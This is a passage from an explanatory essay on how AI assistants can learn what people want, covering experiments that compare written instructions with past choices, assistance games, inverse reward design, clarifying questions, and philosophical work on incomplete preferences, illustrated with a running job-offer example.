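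Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts that people liked or shared generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is limited. It comes from 149 people who liked, shared or replied to posts 961 times in total, and the researchers haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. But the explanation is plausible, because people often reply to posts they object to, and a ranking system that treats every reply as a request for more will show them more of those posts.

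## Do words or choices predict a person better?

Suppose the woman with two job offers wants an assistant to look for other jobs for her. She could describe what she wants, or give the assistant a list of jobs she has accepted and turned down. To find out which would help more, researchers need a description and a record of past choices from the same person, plus new decisions to predict. Ellis and Huang collected all three in their experiment on lotteries.

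### Thirteen lotteries and a few sentences

The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, mostly because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with closer averages and more possible prizes, and six tested for inconsistencies that economists have often found in such choices. The participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs similar to the first.

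For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave the 13 original choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and the written instructions to another. Both copies predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that either agent picked. They didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' picks with their own later choices, so they had no reason to choose in a way that made the agents look accurate. The researchers also tried giving Claude less information, or different information:

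| What Claude received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is too large to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Claude could predict most choices without knowing anything about the person, presumably because many people choose alike. Giving it the instructions raised its accuracy by six percentage points, to 71%, and giving it the choices instead raised it by nine, to 74%.

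No method could have come close to 100% accuracy. Four of the five hard pairs in the first set came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where most people gave different answers to at least some repeated questions. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model to each person's choices, and it predicted 75% of the new choices, not significantly more than Claude did.

Claude predicted a person about as well from their choices in two hard pairs, or in two of the pairs that tested for inconsistencies, as from all the instructions they had written. Two easy pairs were not enough, because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Similarly, if the woman turned down job C, which was worse on both pay and company, her assistant would learn nothing about how she weighs pay against company.

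### Would better instructions have closed the gap?

Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. To test this, they showed Claude each participant's 13 choices and asked it to write instructions, following the same directions the participants had. Another copy of Claude, given only these instructions, predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the agent that saw the choices. So words can convey nearly everything Claude could learn from the choices. The participants wrote less useful instructions even though they had the same choices in front of them.

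People's instructions were much shorter than Claude's, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people. Someone who writes "go for the highest prize if the chance is good" hasn't said how good the chance has to be.

This is evidence of inarticulacy, but it doesn't show that people had a definite rule in mind and couldn't express it. Claude worked from the participants' behaviour, not their thoughts, so its success shows only that a better description of that behaviour was possible. Some participants may have known their rule but lacked the words for it. Others may have decided pair by pair and made up a rule when they had to write one. Still others may have stopped too soon, like the students who added several objectives to their lists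 after being warned that first lists are usually incomplete. Ellis and Huang didn't test whether a similar warning would have improved the instructions.

Their other evidence that people are inarticulate is weaker. The accuracy gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when a participant's instructions resembled Claude's, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

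The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. When it used instructions it had written from people's choices, only 71% of its predictions were correct, no better than with people's own instructions. With Claude's instructions it reached 74%, so Claude's instructions didn't help only because their wording suited Claude. But GPT-5.4's weaker instructions show that a language model can fail to describe a set of choices well even when it can see all of them.

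### People whose choices don't follow a simple rule

Choices were the better predictor for 46% of participants, instructions were better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Much of the difference depended on how closely a person's choices followed expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. According to the theory, a person multiplies the value she puts on each prize in a lottery by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the lottery with the highest total.

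Suppose a man prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. When both probabilities are divided by four, he prefers the 20% chance of $40 to the 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. If $30 is worth more to him than 80% of what $40 is worth, then 25% of what $30 is worth must be more than 20% of what $40 is worth. The French economist Maurice Allais described violations of this general kind in 1953, and researchers have seen them many times since. Six of the 13 pairs were tests for these violations, and some used the same probabilities as this example.

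Each participant could show up to four such violations in the first set of choices, and three quarters showed at least one. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional violation, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent that had the instructions, but by only 2.6 points for the agent that had the choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory only has to convey how much more a large prize is worth to her than a small one. The man in the example would also have to say that he pays extra for certainty, which he may never have noticed, even though his choices contain this information.

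Carelessness might also explain the pattern, since a careless person might both choose erratically and write poor instructions. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for characteristics measured at the end of the experiment, but those measures may not reflect how carefully someone wrote the instructions.

### Which agent did people trust?

Before seeing the new lotteries, participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them in one of the sets that might determine their bonus. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

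Most participants (82%) delegated to the agent that they later guessed had done at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. People who trusted their instructions expected them to be the better guide, when on average their choices were. Those who trusted their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated how much better their choices would do.

The two agents made different predictions on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three out of 13, so luck on one or two could decide which agent came out ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't understand themselves, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to let users choose how a machine learns about them.

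A machine could use both kinds of evidence, but it would then need a way to resolve conflicts between them. When Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's choices and her instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models. If they are right, a user who supplies both kinds of evidence may be letting the developer decide which one the model follows.

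### The advantage of testing choices with choices

An agent's prediction counted as correct if it matched what the participant later chose. This is a sensible measure, but it gives past choices an advantage. Most of the new lotteries were slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and in two cases the prizes were simply ten times larger. An agent could score well by assuming that a person would do roughly what she had done before, without knowing why. The experiment did not test decisions about insurance or jobs, where the written instructions might have been more useful because a person can write down a concern that applies to all of these decisions.

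The scoring also treats people's mistakes as preferences. Suppose a participant writes "always take the lottery with the higher average payment", but then takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, which pays $32 on average. An agent that follows her instruction is marked wrong on this question, and one that has learned her habit is marked right. Yet if someone pointed out the conflict, she might say she had meant what she wrote. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for example because she gives in to immediate rewards or wants to make a good impression.

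Final ends are even further from what the experiment measured, since all the prizes were money. The woman could say in one sentence that she wants money for her brother's university fees. Knowing this would help an assistant a lot in deciding which job to look for, but it might not help an agent predict a single lottery choice. So we can't infer much from the three-point lead for choices about whether words or choices are better evidence of what a person ultimately wants.

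### Different instructions for the same goal

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) assigned participants a goal and asked them to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between those prices left both better off. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 difference their agents captured.

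Everyone therefore had the same determinate end, and personal tastes should have made no difference. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Imas and colleagues converted the text of each person's instructions into a list of numbers and found that differences in the text explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Using a better language model made little difference. In its summary of the work, Chicago Booth, Imas's business school, calls the ability to instruct an agent to serve one's own objective "machine fluency".

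This shows that an agent may serve a person badly even if she knows exactly what she wants, but it isn't evidence that people can't state their ends. Anyone in the experiment could have written "get me the best price", which states the end completely. They differed in how well they could tell an agent how to achieve it, which depends on knowing how to bargain as well as how to write. The lottery experiment is closer to the woman's difficulty, because people had to describe their own attitude to risk. She may need to tell her assistant both what she wants and how to get it, and she could be good at one and bad at the other.

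### Reasons behind a rating

When people compare two AI answers to help train a model, their choice may not express their values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied why people preferred one answer to another. They used PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey, talked with language models and explained which responses they liked. The researchers kept only the conversations about values or controversial topics, where values should matter most, and had a language model sort the explanations by the reasons people gave.

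Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many people gave several reasons. Yao and colleagues also estimated how much the values expressed in the preferred and rejected answers differed. Even in the quarter of cases where they differed most, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned values, compared with 5.7% in the quarter where they differed least.

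These percentages probably understate the influence of values. As the stocking experiment showed, people can leave out something that affected their choice when they explain it. Someone may also call an answer helpful because it took her religious beliefs seriously, and a language model that sorts her explanation may count only the helpfulness. Still, the finding makes it risky to treat a preferred answer as a statement of values.

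Asking people directly about their values also has problems, because their general answers can be a poor guide to what they put first in a specific situation. Yao and colleagues asked over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a standard questionnaire about their general values and to rank the values that mattered to them in specific situations, such as a question about family duties. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values she would put first in a specific situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, people put conformity above independence in questions about law and justice, but put independence well above conformity in questions about their own path in life.

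The participants also wrote an answer to each specific question, and a language model judged that 95% of these answers fitted the values they had just ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values in the ranking, the figure fell to 84.5%. This suggests people can say which values lie behind a particular answer, but the test was easy because the instructions told participants to base their answers on the values they had ranked.

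Their reasons also revealed differences that their conclusions did not. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. They might disagree about whether to hold a company responsible for a true report that was likely to cause a panic.

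People who use the same word can disagree in a similar way. The PRISM survey also asked participants to describe in two to five sentences how an AI system should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 replies and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for anything else. But some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted to hear every side and make up their own minds. A few wanted the system to state unpopular facts they thought it was suppressing. No single policy would satisfy all of them. People who all say they want happiness may likewise have quite different lives in mind.

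The written replies also contained conditions that a choice between two answers can't express, such as that the system should sound human only if the user asks. But they averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and not everything people cared about. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because two researchers who independently classified a sample of the replies agreed only moderately.

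### Letting people answer "neither"

Ellis and Huang's participants had to pick a lottery in every pair, even when they couldn't rank the two. Some of their choices may therefore have expressed no preference, and an agent that failed to predict those choices wouldn't be missing anything about the person.

Research on language models' own preferences shows how much forcing a choice can affect the results. These studies compare a model's stated preferences, the general principles it endorses, with its revealed preferences, the options it picks in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) required models to pick one of two answers and found that small changes to a question often reversed the choice. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with their choices in moral dilemmas.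 When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" about the values but still had to pick a side in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much better than when every answer was forced. For one large Llama model from Meta, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give these neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The study excluded neutral answers from the rankings, so in many cases few choices remained to compare.

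People would not necessarily behave in the same way. But if the woman's assistant lets her answer "neither" when he shows her pairs of jobs, he will avoid recording preferences she doesn't have. He will also need a way to use those answers, because discarding them may leave him with very little information about the difficult pairs, where he most needs her help.

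## How can a learner use a stated objective without taking it literally?

Suppose the woman's assistant is a computer program, and she tells it to find her the best-paid job in her field. If it follows her instruction literally, it may send her to an oil rig. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. But the program can't ignore her instruction either, because it is evidence of what she wants. Engineers have developed several methods that treat a stated objective this way and leave the machine uncertain about what else the person wants.

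### A game in which one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a person and a machine as two players in what researchers now call an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. Chance picks a reward function from a set of possible ones, with probabilities that both players know.
2. The person sees which one it is, but the machine doesn't.
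3. Both players act, and each sees what the other does.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function.

The machine can score well only by finding out what the person wants, so nobody has to instruct it to learn, and she has a reason to teach it. It learns her desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should bring her coffee rather than start to want coffee itself.

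In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The machine watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. If *θ* is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But a machine that expects her to act as if she were alone, and starts out treating every *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, will infer from two staples only that *θ* is below 0.5. It will act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine will make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

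A person who knows that a machine is learning from her has a reason to behave differently. She might apply for a job in a distant city just to show the machine that she would consider moving. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would treat the application as an attempt to get that job. In simulations with 500 different reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that simply earned the most reward.

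Assistance games are hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to do the calculation without assuming that the person acts rationally. But researchers still worked with fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts what house the player is building and what the player will do next, and uses these predictions to plan its own actions.

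Human players needed fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people play to train it. Models that assumed near-perfect play predicted real players badly, and the best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded games. The researchers gave each player a house to build, so the players' goals were unusually definite.

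### Reading an instruction in its context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward function that someone has written down. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that covers those. The robot then comes to lava, for which her function gives a meaningless score, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight in.

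Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it would produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let *s* be the function she states, *r* the one she really wants the robot to pursue, and *M* the environment she is thinking of. Let *V*(*s*, *r*, *M*) be how much of *r* a robot would collect on average in *M* if it pursued *s*. Then:

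P(*s* given *r* and *M*) is proportional to exp(*β* × *V*(*s*, *r*, *M*))

The number *β* measures how good she is at designing reward functions. To infer what she wants, the robot reverses this with Bayes' rule:

P(*r* given *s* and *M*) is proportional to P(*r*) × exp(*β* × *V*(*s*, *r*, *M*)) / *Z*(*r*)

Here P(*r*) is the prior probability of *r*, and *Z*(*r*) is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have stated. A possible objective becomes more probable if her statement would have served it well compared with the other statements she could have made.

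The environment Alice had in mind contained no lava. She could have written the same function whether she hated lava, liked it or had no opinion, so the robot can't infer her preference from the function. In simulations, the robot sampled possible objectives and chose a route that would turn out well even under the worst of them. It reliably avoided the lava in simple versions of the task, but did less well when a program first had to classify each patch of ground as one of the types Alice had thought of.

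The woman may have asked for the best-paid job while thinking of her home town, where she would see her friends equally often in any job. She could have given this instruction whether she put a weight of 0.8 or 0.3 on pay, with the rest on company, so it is very little evidence of how she weighs the two. Suppose a local job scores 6 for pay and 8 for company, while a distant one scores 9 and 2. A literal assistant would pick the distant job. That job is better if pay has a weight of 0.8 (7.6 to 6.4), but the local job is better if the weight is 0.3 (7.4 to 4.1). A cautious assistant would recommend the local job or ask her.

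Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that robots would need to ask the designer questions. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but if the woman always plays down her friendships because she is embarrassed to need people, her statements will mislead the assistant in the same direction every time.

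Later work also avoids taking the stated objective literally. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a stated reward function as an approximation of a true one that is too complex to write down exactly. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with ambiguous instructions, which it clarifies and uses to work out which features of a situation matter to the person. On preferences that were not in the training data, the method worked best with clarified instructions.

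### Words and choices in one calculation

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended this approach to many other kinds of behaviour, treating each one as a choice even when nobody has listed the options. The machine has to work out what else the person could have done, and what each option would have meant for the machine's own behaviour. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so she probably prefers a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. If someone says "do not go into the water", the robot could obey by standing still, but she probably doesn't want that, because she could have just told it to stay where it was.

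Jeon and colleagues use the same logistic rule as standard inverse reinforcement learning, where *β* measures how sensitive people's choices are to differences in reward. The machine combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate *β* for each source.

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that pay has a weight of 0.8 in the woman's happiness or that it has a weight of 0.3, and thinks them equally likely. She says she wants to be happy. She would say this in either case, so the probabilities stay at 0.5. Then she says that company matters most. The assistant assumes she would say so with probability 0.8 if the weight of pay is 0.3, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0.8, since people sometimes say what sounds better. The probability that the weight is 0.3 is now:

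(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

But then she takes job A. At a weight of 0.8, job A is worth 7 to her and job B 4.8. At a weight of 0.3, they are worth 4.5 and 6.8. How far her choice should change the assistant's mind depends on the sensitivity it assumes:

| Assumed sensitivity (*β*) | Chance she takes job A if the weight is 0.8 | Chance she takes job A if the weight is 0.3 | Probability that the weight is 0.3, after her statement and her choice |
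|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

If the assistant can't learn more before recommending another job, it should act on its average estimate of the weight, which is 0.69 in the first row and 0.49 in the second. Job A is better only if the weight is above 0.56, so the assistant should look for more jobs like A in the first case and more like B in the second. The recommendation changes at a sensitivity of about 0.45. The woman has said and done the same things in both cases, so whether the assistant believes her words or her choice depends on how reliably it assumes she chooses.

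Observing more choices would not necessarily reveal the right sensitivity, because behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how she chooses, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots in simulated assistance games did best when they assumed the teacher was moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many objectives that lead to the same path. But the teacher was simulated, so this result doesn't show how reliable people are. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

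Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the objective is fixed. If the woman tells three friends that company matters most and the assistant counts each remark separately, the probability that the weight is 0.3 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But if she says it because it sounds better, she has the same reason to say it to all three, and the repetitions add very little evidence.

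### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant that is unsure can ask. Jeon and colleagues suggested that a robot should request whichever kind of feedback would reduce its uncertainty most. In their experiments, the robot requested demonstrations at first and comparisons later. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues object that reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. If the woman's weight for pay is either 0.7 or 0.9, the assistant doesn't need to ask which, because job A is better than job B at both.

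Their assistant uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to score how well each possibility fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. In the second row of the table, for example, the assistant would recommend a job like B. There is a 37% chance that this is a mistake, which would leave the woman 2.2 units worse off, so a question that revealed her weight would be worth about 0.8 units. In the first row, the same question would be worth about 0.5. If the trouble of answering amounts to 0.6 units, the assistant should ask only in the second row.

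In a test with household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It often acted without asking when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think.

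*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask the most valuable questions by rewarding it for how much of a user's intention it recovers in a few rounds. In both studies, language models simulated the users. The researchers gave these simulated users their intentions in advance, so they had something definite to reveal when asked.

### Letting a language model conduct the interview

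In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked each of 388 people about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short description of their preferences. Others spent five minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions or made up examples for them to judge. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had told it.

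GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the researchers also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions in every setting, although the difference for the stolen bread could have been due to chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

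For email addresses, the written descriptions were slightly worse than no information. This may have been chance, but some people also wrote rules they didn't follow. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". An assistant that took this rule literally would reject addresses its user wanted to allow. Li and colleagues suggest that people may not clearly and completely understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects.

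Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a dialogue to help people think as well as answer. In the main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent collect apples and rubbish on a small farm divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to teach the system what it means for the agent to behave respectfully:

1. The system shows a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour, and the user says whether each is respectful and why.
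2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others she might consider.
3. The user responds. If she has changed her mind, she can go back over the examples.
4. The system asks about a further example whose label it finds hard to predict.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour.

A second study asked nine other people how a self-driving car should act when it can't avoid harming someone. Both studies compared the full system with a similar one that collected explained examples but had no reflective dialogue. In the farm study, the full system matched people's later judgements 68% of the time and the simpler one 59%, after adjusting for how often each answer occurred. In the car study the figures were 65% and 53%, but with only nine participants, the true improvement could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points.

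Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 labelled scenarios from each participant. These did worse than the dialogue on the farm (59%) but much better in the car study (79%). The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, but it took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which was longer than participants took to label all 50 scenarios. So the dialogue was worth the time for respect, which people understood in very different ways, but not for the car dilemmas. The system used GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better.

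### Does reflection uncover values or form them?

Participants in the farm study often began with simple ideas of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and added to them as they saw more examples. Several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider, though others kept their original view. As with the master lists of objectives, it is unclear whether the suggestions reminded people of existing concerns or gave them new ones. If the concerns were new, the system recorded preferences that it had helped to construct.

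The accuracy figures don't show which happened, because participants judged the test scenarios after the dialogue. Suppose the system suggests that a respectful agent picks up rubbish before apples, and a participant adopts the idea on the spot. She will then judge the scenarios by it, and the full system will predict her answers better than one that knows nothing about the conversation. The researchers could have asked participants to judge some scenarios before the dialogue. They could also have randomly varied the suggestions to see whether participants' judgements followed them.

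Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing how many people answered yes to each test question after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a description. They found no difference, but the groups had only 20 to 30 members each, and individuals could have changed their answers in opposite directions without changing the totals. Writing a description also makes people think, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have said without reflection.

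It is risky to judge a dialogue only by how well the system predicts what the person says next, because the system can improve its score either by understanding her better or by leading her to a simpler view that is easier to predict. If the assistant asks the woman whether she wants to be famous in her profession, she may start to want that, and different questions would have left her with a different wish.

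### If there is no true objective

These methods all assume that the person has a true objective. In the original assistance game, that objective is fixed from the start and the person can see it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows the true reward implicitly, even if she writes down the wrong one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective. These assumptions suit someone who can't put her objective into words but can reveal it through her choices and corrections. They fit less well if she doesn't know her own end, and not at all if it is indeterminate.

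Suppose the woman puts no definite weight on pay. Over several months she is asked a hundred times which of the two jobs she prefers, and she picks job A 52 times. An assistant that considers only weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and assumes a sensitivity of 1, will assign a probability above 99.99% to 0.8. If she had picked job A 48 times, it would have assigned a probability above 99% to 0.3. Changing four of her hundred answers would switch the assistant from near certainty in one weight to near certainty in the other, though both conclusions are false.

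A longer list of possible weights would help with prediction. The assistant would probably settle on a weight of about 0.56, which makes the jobs equally good. It would then expect a small pay rise to make her prefer job A, but someone who can't rank the jobs may still be unable to rank them after the rise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless its list of possible objectives includes a reasonable approximation of the true one, and no list can include that if she has no true objective.

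Once the assistant is nearly certain, it would also stop consulting her about something she has yet to decide, because it would calculate that another question is worth almost nothing. If she told it that she hadn't made up her mind, an assistant that allows only for definite weights could treat that remark only as evidence for one weight or another, or as no evidence.

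## What should a learner aim at if the person has no definite end?

Suppose the woman with two job offers tells her assistant that any weight for pay from 0.4 to 0.7 would describe what she wants equally well. An assistant that assumes she has one true weight will conclude that the weight lies somewhere in this range and that she doesn't know where. If it treats every weight in the range as equally likely, it will act on the average, 0.55. At that weight job A is worth 5.75 to her and job B 5.8, so the assistant will recommend job B. If she had said 0.72 instead of 0.7, a trivial difference in how she described her indecision, the average would have been 0.56 and the assistant would have recommended job A.

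Averaging makes sense if she has a definite weight that the assistant doesn't know. The probabilities then describe how likely each weight is to be the real one, and asking her more questions could narrow down the possibilities. If she has no definite weight, her preferences are incomplete and the probabilities don't describe anything. The assistant should then keep the whole range and recommend one job over another only if it is better at every weight in the range.

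Job A is better than job B only at weights above 5/9, or about 0.56, so neither job wins under this rule. But the assistant can still give useful advice. Suppose she gets another offer, job D, which scores 5 for pay and 9 for company:

| Job | Pay | Company | Value at a weight of 0.4 | Value at a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

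Job D beats job B by one unit at every weight from 0 to 1, so she can rule out job B even if she isn't sure where her range begins and ends. Job A is better than job D only if the weight of pay is above 2/3, that is, if pay matters more than twice as much to her as company. The assistant can't decide for her whether pay matters that much, but it can tell her that her choice between A and D depends on it.

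### Are the two jobs equally good?

Neither job A nor job B is better for her, but that doesn't make them equally good, as an assistant might conclude. The philosophers Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang have argued for this by considering small improvements. If the two jobs were equally good, anything better than job B would also be better than job A. Job D is better than job B, but it isn't better than job A, because some of the weights she accepts make job A better than job D. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, while Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

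Others think the woman is simply ignorant. Donald Regan argued that people can always compare the value of two options in principle, even when nobody knows the answer. On his view, she hesitates over job D for the same reason she hesitated over job B. *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations* (2014) develops a related idea in decision theory. It assumes only that a person could decide between any two situations with enough information, which might have to be extremely precise.

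But a person who is merely ignorant should respond to the improvement. If the woman's true weight were equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, job A would have a 48% chance of being better than job B, but only an 11% chance of being better than job D. So she should lean strongly towards job D, whereas someone with incomplete preferences need not lean either way. Chang also argued that a person can be stuck between coffee and tea even after tasting both, when it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

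John Broome suggested in 1997 that "better" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and there may be no exact salary at which job A becomes better for her. A range of weights fits this view as well as it fits Raz's, since each weight can represent one way to make "better for her" precise. On either view, no further question would uncover a hidden answer, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between Raz and Broome. But further questions might help if Regan is right, so the assistant needs to consider whether he is.

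Decision theorists have long doubted that rational people must be able to rank everything. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that this requirement, called completeness, is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), people often defend the axiom by saying that everyone eventually makes choices. The woman will probably take one of the jobs, but her choice won't show that she ranked it first.

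### Can a recruiter exploit her?

The main argument that she ought to have complete preferences resembles the story of the stamp collector. Suppose the woman has an offer of job D. A recruiter offers to swap it for job A, and she agrees because she doesn't prefer either one. He then offers to swap job A for job B, and she agrees for the same reason. She now has the offer of job B, which is worse than job D at every weight.

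The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used an argument of this kind to defend completeness in 2022. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Steve Petersen later formalized. The reply is that the woman can follow a rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may swap job D for job A, but she will then refuse job B.

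This rule makes her choices depend on the past. Two women with the same range of weights may both hold job A, yet only the one who once gave up job D has to refuse job B. Gustafsson's argument assumes that the rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, which excludes the rule. But it seems reasonable for her to remember what she gave up, and an assistant could easily keep the record for her. She could also avoid the loss by choosing any weight in her range and sticking to it. The argument therefore gives her a reason to coordinate her choices, but not to think that she had a definite weight all along.

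Uncertain outcomes are harder to deal with. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the dominant approach represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and values an uncertain option at its average utility under each function. Suppose an agency offers to toss a coin to decide whether the woman gets job A or job B. The coin toss is worth 5.7 to her at a weight of 0.4 and 5.85 at a weight of 0.7. Job E scores 6 on both pay and company, so it is worth 6 at every weight and she prefers it to the coin toss. But she doesn't prefer job E to either job the coin toss could give her, because job A is worth 6.5 at a weight of 0.7 and job B is worth 6.4 at a weight of 0.4.

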